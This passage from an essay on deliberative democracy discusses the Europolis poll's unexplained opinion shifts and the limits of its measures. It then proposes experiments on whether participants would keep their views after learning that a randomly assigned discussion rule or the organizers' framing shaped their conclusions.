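Before the discussion, students' ideology strongly predicted their views on affirmative action, but afterward it hardly did. Neblo had expected this to happen if people stopped asking what they wanted as individuals and began asking what the group should do. But ideology would also have become a weaker predictor if students had simply adopted whatever their own group said. The result is therefore consistent with the shift Neblo described but doesn't prove that it happened.

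Participants in Europolis, the EU-wide deliberative poll of 2009, changed their minds for reasons that Sanders could not identify. On scales from 0 to 10, their average support for immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79 over about four months, while the control group's barely moved. Their support for fighting climate change, even at some cost to the economy, rose from 5.87 to 6.32, while the control group's rose from 5.56 to 5.80. Sanders tested whether what people learned, the quality of discussion, conformity or the arguments they heard could explain the changes, and found four statistically significant links across eight attitudes, about as many as chance would produce.

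Sanders's measures were rough and may have missed the real cause. He judged the quality of discussion by participants' own ratings, and the strength of the arguments by how useful participants said each source had been. He suspects that the organizers, who tend to be liberal-minded academics, may have unintentionally given the event a liberal atmosphere.

This is a problem for historical endorsement, because Europolis participants who wanted to know why they had become more liberal on immigration could not have found out. They might have approved if the cause was a good argument and objected if it was the organizers' outlook. Marta's recording could have the same limitation. It would show her what people said, but not whether any remark changed her mind, or which one.

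### Telling people about the other result

The experiments in Geneva, Finland and New Haven measured what people thought after deliberating, not whether they would stand by it after learning how groups under another procedure had ended up. To find out, researchers would first need a procedure that reliably changes opinions, established with many more groups than in Geneva. They could then return to the participants and randomly give them different information before asking for their views again:

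| What participants hear | What a change in their answers would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | Ordinary drift between surveys |
| How the organizers ran their discussion, and why | The effect of knowing the history |
| That another group of residents reached a different conclusion | The effect of disagreement |
| That similar residents, assigned by lot to a different opening rule, reached a different conclusion | The effect of knowing that the rule mattered |

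If the last message moved people more than the one about ordinary disagreement, that would suggest they care about the role of chance in forming their views, not just about the fact that others disagree. Suppose groups under one rule average 7 out of 10 and groups under the other average 5. If both sides move halfway toward the middle, the gap falls from 2 points to 1. If neither moves, people may have reasons that still hold after they read the message, or they may just be stubborn. Asking them to explain the other side's best argument would help tell which.

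A researcher could tell a participant how people with similar starting opinions had changed on average under a different rule, but not what she herself would have concluded. She could reasonably think that she would have been an exception. If 60 percent of those people reached the opposite conclusion from hers, she has less reason to worry that her view depended on the rule than if 95 percent did.

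Researchers could also measure how much experiencing a procedure makes people approve of it. Before the discussions, they would describe both opening rules to everyone, without giving any results, and ask how fair each one seemed. They would ask again afterward. The effect would be present if people in Marta's position came to prefer her rule and people in Julia's position came to prefer hers. Researchers would share the results only after this second rating, to see whether people then judged the rules by the answers they had led to.

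Sanders proposes running deliberative polls that differ only in how the organizers present the event. If a more conservative presentation led people to more conservative conclusions, researchers could tell all the participants and ask whether they still stood by their views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment would be cheaper to extend. A researcher could show philosophers how the order of the trolley cases had shifted people's ratings, let them revise their own, and check whether those who had seen the cases in opposite orders now agreed.
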